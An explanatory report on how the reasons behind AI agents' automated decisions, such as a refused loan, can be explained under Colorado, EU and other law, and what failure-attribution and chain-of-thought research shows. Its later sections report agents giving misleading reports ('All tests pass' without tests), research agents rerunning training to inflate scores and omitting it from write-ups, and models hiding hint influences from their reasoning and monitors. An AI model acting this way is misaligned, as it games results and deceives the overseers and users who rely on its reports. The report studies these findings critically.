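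The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the start date of Colorado's AI Act moved from February to June 2026, while businesses criticised the act and it drew a federal legal challenge. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive". According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments.

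Colorado's replacement law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Its threshold is much lower than California's, because the technology only has to "materially influence" the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines this as output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A lender whose employee carefully reviews every refusal would therefore fall outside California's rules but still be covered by Colorado's.

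In employment, the Act covers only jobs that may create an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes technology used for fraud prevention. Drivers suspected of fraud, like those who challenged Uber, would probably have no right to an explanation in Colorado.

For our applicant in Denver, the Act works as follows:

1. Before the decision, the lender gives her a clear notice that it uses ADMT. A prominent notice near the online application form is enough.
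2. Within 30 days of the refusal, it sends her a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the agent played, and tells her what rights she has.
3. If she asks, it gives her the agent's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied this information.
4. She can also request her data, correct factual errors in it and ask for a human to review the refusal.

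The new text drops the duty to state the principal reasons. The lender must describe the agent's role, much as under the first part of Article 86 of the EU AI Act, but the state Act itself doesn't require it to explain why the result went against the applicant. For loans this matters little, since ECOA already requires reasons, and a lender can send a single notice if it satisfies both laws. A job applicant loses more, because no federal law requires a notice giving those reasons. The state Act leaves the detailed content of the disclosures to the state's Attorney General, whose rules could require some of this explanation.

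The last step would probably help our applicant more than any explanation. The reviewer must be trained and have authority to overturn the refusal. They must consider the available primary evidence, including the bank transactions that show her new salary, and must not simply follow the agent's output. The right to correct data excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so she could not directly dispute the low score, but she could correct the "unemployed" entry because it is a factual error.

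However, the lender has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that refuses 300 small loans a day would be tempted to argue that reviews cost too much. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the state has adopted its rules, which set out when a company may decline a request for review. The rules also extend the Act to loan servicing and debt collection, so it could cover an agent that manages existing loans.

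Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, writes that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan. This seems slightly too strong, because the Act requires the bank to tell customers how to request their personal data, and customers must then make the request. The Act also lets a deployer withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer that it is doing so, whereas a lender in the EU cannot decide for itself whether to withhold them.

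Colorado requires deployers to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after the decision, while the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. But Colorado's law does not specifically require a record of each step an agent took. The records it gives as examples are version identifiers and lists of changes to the system.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, so our applicant could not sue under it. Penalties are up to $20,000 per violation. The Attorney General's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement is not binding and does not define those words. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between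 the final rules and the duty to comply. It is a business lobby, but it has a point about timing, since companies have had only weeks to study the final text.

### Can the federal government override the states?

The federal government has tried to stop state AI laws through both legislation and executive action. A budget bill would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove that provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. The order also called for a single national standard and criticised Colorado's 2024 act in particular.

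An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law by passing a statute, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. Neither Congress nor a court had stopped the California and Colorado rules by 20 November 2026, when Zweifel-Keegan still expected both to start on 1 January. The remaining threat to Colorado's timetable is a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the lawsuit could delay the new law.

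FCRA, an older statute, could also limit what Colorado can demand of lenders, because it bars states from adding requirements on subjects that its own adverse-action provisions regulate. In 2022 the CFPB interpreted these limits on state law narrowly, but it withdrew that interpretation on the same day as the two circulars. A lender that refused someone because of a credit report might therefore argue that Colorado cannot require it to disclose more than FCRA requires. The argument would be weaker if the agent relied only on bank transactions and the application form. It is untested because the new Act is not yet in force.

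Cities have made rules as well, such as New York City's requirement for audits of hiring software.

### Five other countries

The rules elsewhere differ most in what the explanation has to contain. Canada appears here through Quebec, whose law is the most specific.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must explain | What they must explain | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | "High-impact" AI, including loan screening | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services using it | The result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data, as far as technically feasible | In force since January 2026; fines of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000), with an initial grace period |
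| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An automated decision with a major effect on a person's rights and interests | The organisation handling the personal data | The decision, on request; the article does not specify the content | In force since November 2021; fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for serious breaches |
| Quebec, private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | A decision based exclusively on automated processing | The business that uses the data to decide | On request, the data used, and the reasons, principal factors and parameters behind the decision | In force since September 2023; administrative penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
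| Australia, Privacy Act amendments | A computer program makes, or substantially helps make, a decision that could significantly affect someone | Organisations covered by the Privacy Act | In the privacy policy, the kinds of data used and of decisions made | In force from 10 December 2026; enforced by the privacy regulator |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 (Senate text) | A high-risk AI system affects a person | The companies that develop or use the system | The system's decision, recommendation or prediction | A bill, passed by the Senate in December 2024; no force until enacted |

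Quebec's rule would help our applicant most. If she asked, she would learn the reasons for the refusal and the data behind it, and the lender would have to let her put her case to an employee who could review the decision. The rule also applies however minor the decision is. If a shop's agent refuses a €20 refund without human involvement, the shop owes the customer an explanation in Quebec. Article 22 of the GDPR would not require one unless the refusal had a significant effect. Quebec's rule does not apply, however, if a person takes a real part in the decision.

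Australia's rule would help her least. It requires disclosure about the organisation's decisions in general, so the lender could comply by stating in its privacy policy that a computer program uses income and employment data to decide on loans. She would learn nothing about the entry "unemployed". The rule does cover programs that only assist a human decision-maker, so it will apply to many organisations that Quebec's rule would not cover.

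The words "technically feasible" make it uncertain how South Korea's duty applies to agents. A provider might argue that nobody can reliably say which of an agent's twenty steps produced a result. In the EU, that argument would mostly fail after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act separately gives people a right to request an explanation of fully automated decisions, and a borrower who was refused a loan would probably use that right first.

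Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law already lets a person request a review of a decision based solely on automated processing. The controller must also provide clear information about the decision's criteria and procedures if asked. The bill would add an AI-specific right to an explanation.

Singapore has taken a different approach, with a voluntary framework for agents.

### Main reasons, or the procedure applied

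American credit law and EU data protection law require different explanations for a decision such as a refused loan. ECOA requires the main reasons for the outcome, while the GDPR requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to the person's data.

In Denver, the lender could send a notice that gives "income" as the principal reason. This would be specific in the sense that the commentary allows, and would accurately name a factor that the lender's model scored. The applicant has a salary, so she would know that something was wrong, but she might reasonably conclude that the lender thought her salary too low and apply elsewhere for a smaller loan. A better notice would be "our records show that you are unemployed", which she could correct with one payslip. I expect a careful lender would send the better notice, but since the 2023 circular was withdrawn, it is less clear that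 a lender must.

In the EU, the lender could not stop at "income", because the procedure includes the finding about her job at step 6.

So the EU approach suits agents better when the mistake lies several steps before the decision. But the American approach has practical advantages. The lender must send the applicant either the reasons or a notice of her right to them by a deadline, so she doesn't have to know that the law exists. She is entitled to the reasons even if a person made the decision. ECOA also requires the reasons to be accurate, with no exception for trade secrets, so the five years of argument in CK's case would have been harder to start.

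The lender also needs different records to meet each duty. It could write the American notice from the figures entered into its scoring model and the resulting score. To write the European explanation, it would need to know what the sub-agent replied, how the agent interpreted that reply, and that this led to the entry for income.

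## Why are multi-step actions harder to explain than single decisions?

To tell the applicant which procedure it "actually applied", the lender has to trace a false entry at step 6 through to the email at step 12. Most methods for explaining AI do not do this kind of tracing, because researchers built them for systems that run one input through one fixed model and return one output, as the lender's scoring model does at step 9.

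Feature attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs. The best-known, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. In an invented example, the scoring model gives an average applicant 50 points. With only this applicant's income filled in, the score is 20. With only her credit history it is 55, and with both it is 30. Income lowers her score by 30 points when it is added first and by 25 when it is added second, so SHAP gives it the average, −27.5. Credit history gets +7.5, and the two add up to −20, the difference between her score and the average applicant's.

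Counterfactual explanations need less arithmetic because they come from changing an input and rerunning the same model. Both methods would work on step 9 and correctly point to her income, but neither could show why the income was zero.

### What changes with an agent

The scoring model weighs the same criteria for everyone, whereas the agent chooses which checks and inputs to use for each applicant. Feature attribution can therefore miss the main reason for a result. Here, the main reason was that the agent failed to use the salary in the bank transactions. Because that salary had no effect on the result, an attribution method would give it a contribution of about zero.

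The agent's actions also depend on chance, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the agent interprets "her job ended on 31 March" as unemployment 70% of the time and looks for a new salary the other 30%. The applicant could then resubmit the same form and have a 30% chance of getting the loan. We can therefore explain only how much a change would have improved her chances with the agent, whereas with the scoring model we can say whether the change would have altered the decision.

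Many agents also keep notes from earlier tasks. If this one noted in May, while handling another customer's case, that people whose job has ended have no income, that note is part of the reason for the June refusal. Ordinary integrity checks would not catch the error because, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out, a stored item can be intact and still be wrong.

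The data and model that an agent relies on also keep changing, which is another reason why rerunning a trajectory is a poor substitute for recording it. A credit file fetched in June may be different in July. If the vendor has replaced the language model by then, the lender can no longer query the system that made the decision.

Sub-agents add handoffs, and an agent can misread a correct result that it receives. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents looking for the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. The loan agent misread the sub-agent's reply in the same way, and anyone who checked only whether the reply was true would have missed the error.

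The older methods may not work on whole trajectories. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that SHAP needs to evaluate every combination of inputs, which makes sense only if each input can be left out while the rest still work. Twelve steps have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, most of them meaningless because some steps depend on others. For example, the agent cannot calculate affordable repayments without an income figure.

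*From Features to Actions* tried to work around this problem. Its baseline was a simple classifier that sorted job adverts into IT and non-IT. Small changes to the text left its ranking of words by importance fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. The researchers then took an airline customer-service agent's runs on 50 tasks and had a language model mark each run for six kinds of fault. They trained a second simple model to predict success from those marks and applied SHAP to it.

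The approach produced sensible averages. For example, the agent had lost track of the task's state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. An engineer could use these figures to decide what to fix first, though 50 tasks is a small sample. But the method could not show which fault had caused a particular run to fail, which is what a refused applicant would want to know.

### How paths and errors multiply

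If the loan agent had only three options at each of its twelve steps, it could take 3¹² = 531,441 different paths. Nobody can test them all in advance. A log shows the path the agent took, but not why it didn't take the others. The agent's reasoning trace may include reasons, but they are not always the real ones.

Long tasks also give errors more chances to occur. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any one error ruins the task. It would then complete a fifty-step task only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

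Real agents break that assumption because they sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. If the agent repaired 70% of its errors before they did harm, the figure would be 0.997⁵⁰, or about 86%. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives some idea of how often agents recover. The study took 62 failed runs of agents doing office work for a simulated online shop, restored each to a random step, and let the same agent repeat its original action and carry on. The agents succeeded 27.7% of the time, although they had failed these tasks repeatedly.

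One error can also cause others, which makes the figure that assumes independent errors too optimistic. Wang and colleagues describe a worse case than the loan, in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

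Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run ended, as the salary did in the loan example, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. These figures understate agents' ability to correct themselves, because the study excluded runs in which the agent recovered fully. The figures also rely on annotation by a language model.

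Self-correction makes agents more useful but makes their actions harder to explain. A long sequence of actions may contain several mistakes that did no harm because the agent corrected them, so an investigator who finds a mistake has not necessarily found the cause of the harm.

### Three questions about cause

Someone who asks what caused a bad result may be asking any of three questions, which often have different answers: which step first went wrong, which step would have changed the result if it had gone differently, or who controlled that step.

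The first wrong step can come long before anyone sees a problem. In an example from *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an agent assumes that a setting is 40 without looking it up. It reuses the number seven steps later, and eight steps after that it shows the user a wrong calculation, which is the only error the user notices. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run.

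For the second question, *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if replacing it and rerunning everything after it changes the outcome. This resembles the legal "but for" test, and several steps can pass it. One of the failed runs in *ReplayRCA* ended without a proper email telling a customer about compensation for late deliveries. Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to repair the run by changing one action. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Two models instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five. With the original actions, the agent had succeeded in one of five attempts from step 43 and none from step 34.

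The trajectory may also omit the party that controlled a step. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs from one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had mostly blamed one of the other agents.

The table applies the questions to the loan.

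| Step | Did it go wrong? | Could a change here have led to approval? | Who controlled it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Ask the sub-agent about her job | Arguably, if the question was too narrow | Yes, by asking about any current job | Software company |
| 6. Record her as unemployed | Yes | Yes | Software company, and the model's developer if the model reads such replies badly |
| 7. Set her income to zero | No, given step 6 | Yes, by using the salary found at step 4 | Software company |
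| 10. Apply the lender's rules | No | Yes, if the rules sent such conflicts to an employee | Lender |
| 12. Email the refusal | No | No, the refusal was already on record | Lender |

The first clear error is at step 6, in the software company's product, but the lender could have prevented the refusal at step 10 with one extra rule. Each company can therefore truthfully point to a step that the other controlled.

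The first two questions can have different answers. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has been in a job for less than three months. The applicant started hers on 1 April and applied in June, so a correct entry at step 6 would not have got her the loan. She might have trouble proving that the error caused her any loss, but she would still be entitled to an explanation that mentions the error, because the agent did apply it to her.

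### Can software find the faulty step?

A lender with thousands of agent runs cannot have people read them all, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution. They usually start with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering questions. Software assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have a median of about 10 steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built team and have a median of about 32 steps. For each run, human annotators identified the responsible agent and the "decisive" step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success.

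Early methods were poor at identifying which step caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that the best of them was about 14% accurate. *FALAT* (2026) and *BLADE* have since improved on that by tracing how the steps depended on each other. *BLADE* also checks whether each agent used its source correctly.

| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FALAT* | Who&When, short | 68.0% | 46.0% |
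| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, short | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| *FALAT* | Who&When, long | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, long | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Deliberately inserted errors | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The 31% accuracy on the long runs, or 18 runs out of 58, is far better than the roughly 3% expected from guessing. But a much simpler method that repeatedly halved the log did equally well in the same tests. Better models do not clearly help. Jiang and colleagues ran their own method with five models from 2026, and it found the right step in 40% to 52% of the short runs and 22% to 31% of the long ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked first on the short runs and fourth on the long ones.

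The last row of the table looks much more encouraging. Its runs come from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failures, each created by researchers inserting an error into a successful run. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on the benchmark's single-agent runs as "nearly saturated".

However, inserted errors may be too easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a word-counting classifier that read one step at a time and so could not compare a claim with anything earlier. It still found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in two of the benchmark's systems. On another benchmark, a similar classifier identified 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones, whereas GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural ones. Deployers face natural errors, so the Who&When rows are probably the better guide.

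The labels are also open to question. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that analysts can reasonably blame different steps for the same failure. Wang and colleagues placed the first error before the official decisive step in 37 of 88 runs. The two placements could both be correct, because the first error is not necessarily the decisive one.

A more basic difficulty is that no single step may have caused the failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) checked 596 failures of customer-service agents for a step that had put success out of reach, and could confirm one in only 66 cases (11%). Mostly the agent had just stopped too soon. Benchmarks tend to label the last step as the error in such cases, so a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, matched the label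 67% to 96% of the time on the sets they examined. An agent that keeps asking for payslips until the applicant gives up would fail in much the same way, and no single request would have caused the failure.

*ReplayRCA* tests diagnoses of failed runs without using labels. A model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action, and the original agent then continues from there five times. The score is the success rate after the repair minus the success rate when the agent repeats its own action. The best of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although its lead over the others was not statistically significant. So current models can often find a repair that works, even if it isn't at the step where the failure began. They are less consistent about which step to repair. Two different models chose the same step 62% of the time, and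 one model that diagnosed every run twice chose the same step both times in 74% of them.

### How accurate would attribution have to be for legal use?

The GDPR and Regulation B each require a true account of one person's case, and neither sets a required accuracy rate. A tool's average accuracy does not show whether it is right in that case. Suppose 20 of the lender's 300 daily refusals rest on a mistake, and the lender copies the tool's answer into its letters. At 54% accuracy, about nine of those 20 people would get a false account of what went wrong, compared with one at 95%. The lender would also have to know which 20 refusals to investigate, whereas the benchmarks start from runs that have already failed.

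For explanations to individuals, it therefore matters more whether someone can check the tool's answer than whether the tool is 80% or 90% accurate. If the tool points to step 6, an employee can open the sub-agent's reply, compare it with the entry "unemployed" and confirm the error within a minute. With this check, even a tool that is right half the time would save work. Without it, the tool would need to be right almost always, and none of the results on natural failures is close to that level.

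In a dispute between the lender and the software company, however, the claimant in an ordinary English or American civil case has to show that its version is more likely than not. A tool that finds the right step in 31% of long runs would not meet even that standard on its own. Finding the right agent is more reliable, at 59% to 73% of long runs, but it does not necessarily identify the responsible company. The content-filter cases show that the real cause can lie with a party neither side has considered.

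Broader questions seem easier to automate. *Verifying the Verifiers* examined whether failed software-engineering runs were the fault of the agent or of a defect in the task. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.929, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's failures to the task. A supplier that used a weaker judge to investigate complaints about its own agent would too often conclude that the customer had set the task badly.

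## Can an agent's own account of its reasons be trusted?

Unlike the scoring model at step 9, the loan agent writes about what it is doing. At step 6, its reasoning trace might read: "Employment ended 31 March. No current employer reported. Treat as unemployed." A language model produces its trace the way it produces all its text, by predicting likely words, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the action. The lender therefore can't safely copy its explanation from the trace and skip failure attribution.

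### Three accounts of one decision

The agent produces its reasoning trace before it acts. The trace then becomes part of the model's input, so it can at least influence what the agent does.

The lender may never see the trace. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI give customers only a short summary. A cheaper and less capable model typically writes it, according to the paper. For the Claude models in that study, the summary was about a fifth as long as the reasoning. One summary left out all the mathematics and covered only the last part of the reasoning, which was about how to format the answer.

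An agent can also give an account afterwards, in a report at the end of a task or in reply to a question. If an employee asks in July why the agent refused the applicant in June, the model normally has no memory of the June run, so it writes a plausible reason from whatever records the lender supplies, much as an outsider would.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they test faithfulness by supplying a reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches from A to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the hint.

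Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They planted biases in prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the sample answers. The models followed these biases but did not mention them in their written explanations.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning traces before answering. They added hints of six kinds to the questions, including an expert's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and an answer supposedly obtained without authorisation. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a more detailed trace is not necessarily a more faithful account of the model's reasons. A model rewarded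 in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, and collected 10,276 switched answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for it. Young suggests that the difference may be due to more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledging them, and possible updates to the model. A second automated method of judging the same traces put the overall rate at 82.6%. Because these percentages depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and judge the traces, a lender could not cite any of them in a letter as a measure of its agent's reliability.

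How often models acknowledged a hint varied with the type of hint. They acknowledged the supposedly stolen answer 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged being told that they had chosen the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. That is a bad sign for agents that keep notes from earlier tasks, because those notes also record what the agent previously concluded.

Young also counted keywords separately in the traces and the final answers. The models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword counts are crude, but a gap this large suggests that a customer who sees only the final answer will often not see an influence that appears in the trace.

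Critics of the hint test think it sets the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might prompt a model to consider an argument that then leads it to its answer, and the trace would report the argument but not the hint. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that Turpin's experiment refutes the naive view that the question affects the answer only through the trace. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* recommends treating the trace as a scratchpad that helps the model plan and remember, rather than as a narrative of its reasoning.

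METR's view makes sense for engineers who read traces to catch dangerous behaviour, since a scratchpad can reveal a plan without recording every influence on it. It is less reassuring for someone who wants the reasons for a decision. If the applicant's postcode had prompted the agent to look for grounds to refuse her, and it had found some, she would most want to know about the postcode. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) concludes that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and warns that people already rely on them in medicine and law.

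### When the influence arrives through a tool

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent gets most of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the hint's location matters. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives evidence of the user's politics. The evidence is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it arrives either in the user's message or, in identical words, as the result of a tool call. One judge model decided whether the answer followed the user's politics and, separately, whether the trace stated an intention to tailor the answer to them.

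The rate of undisclosed influence is f × (1 − d), where f is the share of answers that follow the user's preference and d is the share of those answers whose trace includes the intention to do so. If half the answers follow the preference and the intention appears in 60% of their traces, the undisclosed rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

In all 15 models, undisclosed influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. Raw material also usually made disclosure worse. Instructing the models to name the source of each piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed influence from the user's message rose.

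The loan agent works under the least favourable of these conditions, because it receives the credit file and bank transactions as raw material through tools. But the test covered matters of opinion rather than loans, and it used only one tool call, which the researchers had written in advance. The test was also strict, because it counted a trace as silent if the trace cited the emails but included no explicit decision to act on them.

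A trace can also mention everything relevant and still fail to support the agent's decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds that agents carry out the decisions they state, but those decisions may not follow from their written reasoning. The loan agent might note a salary payment in April and still conclude that the applicant had no job. If the lender copied that reasoning into its letter to her, the letter would support approving the loan instead of explaining the refusal.

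### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Reasoning traces seem more reliable when a model cannot do the task without them. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) repeated an experiment first run on Google's Gemini models, this time with 11 models from six families. Some hints gave the wrong answer directly, while others required a calculation, such as finding the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4. The remainder is 2, which means option C if A is 0.

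With simple hints, models chose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint more often than they chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. With harder hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that used such a hint generally worked it out openly in the trace.

This does not prove that difficulty makes models honest. Some may have ignored the harder hints because they could not decode them or tended not to try. Difficulty also varies by model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for example, can multiply large numbers without writing anything down. More encouragingly, models usually didn't hide even the hints they could have decoded silently, and the rate of concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task.

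On this evidence, the loan agent's trace is probably a good guide to how it calculated affordable repayments at step 8, if the model did the arithmetic in writing. It is a worse guide to step 6, where the mistake was. Going from "her job ended" to "unemployed" takes no intermediate steps, so the model could have reached that conclusion before it wrote any justification.

A lender also cannot assume that findings about one model will hold for its successor. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring models' reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only their actions and outputs. Nine months later, the company released GPT-6 Astra, whose system card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"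 has tumbled for its new Astra model*. If the software company moved its loan agent to a model like this, the traces might become less informative even though the lender had changed nothing.

### What agents report afterwards

Accounts written after the task seem less reliable than traces. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions with real developers. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one in eleven actions.

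A summary has to leave things out, so the low figure is not a serious problem in itself. It is more worrying that, although reports matched actions when agents had followed their plans, the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled that plan. If the loan agent planned at step 2 to compare the applicant's employment with her bank transactions but never did, its report might well include the comparison anyway.

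Some reports also included results that the log did not support, such as "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had run no tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give no reliable overall rate for such claims, because their automated checker was too lenient and agreed poorly with a human reader. They studied only programming sessions.

Research agents have done something similar. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training AI (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). Neither came close to the human method used for comparison. Both then repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make their methods look better. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better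 checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

Little in the write-ups was directly untrue, so someone who checked each sentence could have approved them. The transcripts exposed the problem. This is a strong practical reason to prefer transcripts to write-ups, though neither is fully reliable.

Newer models may report on their work more honestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card showing that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work at a rate of 4.6%, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 also wrote one of the misleading reports for Epoch AI, so honesty about coding work does not extend to every kind of work. Deployers can also avoid relying on an agent's memory or candour by building reports from the log of its run. *Explaining AI Agents Through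 Execution Traces* (2026) found that reports built systematically from such logs were substantially more faithful to the run than reports a model wrote when simply asked for one.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research could help check all these accounts, because it studies the model's internal calculations instead of its words. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to detect from these activations whether, for example, the model is about to use a tool. They can also find a pattern of activations associated with a behaviour, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, they have evidence about its causes that does not depend on the trace.

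*REVEAL* (2026) surveys early attempts to apply such methods to agents. Researchers have detected whether a model needs a tool before it writes anything, predicted task failure from an agent's internal states, and found patterns that distinguish successful trajectories from failed ones. *REVEAL* itself uses the outcomes of whole trajectories to choose which moments to examine, then derives ways of steering the model at those points.

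In the loan case, a probe might detect that the model had information about the new salary when it wrote "unemployed". The lender would then know that the agent had not overlooked the payments, which the lender could not learn from a trace that never mentioned them. But a probe detects only what somebody has trained it to detect, and information can be present in a model without affecting what the model does. The lender could infer from a pattern typical of failed tasks that something was probably wrong with the run, but not why this applicant was refused.

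No current method can turn a model's activations into a list of reasons for twelve steps, some of which happened in a sub-agent or in ordinary software. Most lenders could not use such a method anyway, because companies that rent out their models do not give customers access to the activations. The model's developer could recompute the activations in July if it still had the same version of the model and all the text the model processed in June.

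### People invent reasons too

A defender of traces could answer that human explanations are no more trustworthy, and the law accepts them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares an agent's stated reasoning with doctors' case notes and judges' opinions, which are also self-reported, and audits are still based on them.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides psychological evidence for this comparison. Interviewers asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

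In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Learning related pairs, such as "ocean-moon" for the brand name Tide, doubled the average frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as liking the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their judgements from general beliefs about what usually causes such judgements, rather than observing them directly, and are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Later psychologists criticised some of the statistics and argued that people have more insight than this, at least under some conditions.

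These experiments have the same design as the hint tests, but with people instead of models. They suggest that a loan officer who disliked an applicant's accent could sincerely give "insufficient income" as the reason for denying the loan. Regulation B would require the officer's true reason, but nobody could easily discover that the officer had given a different one.

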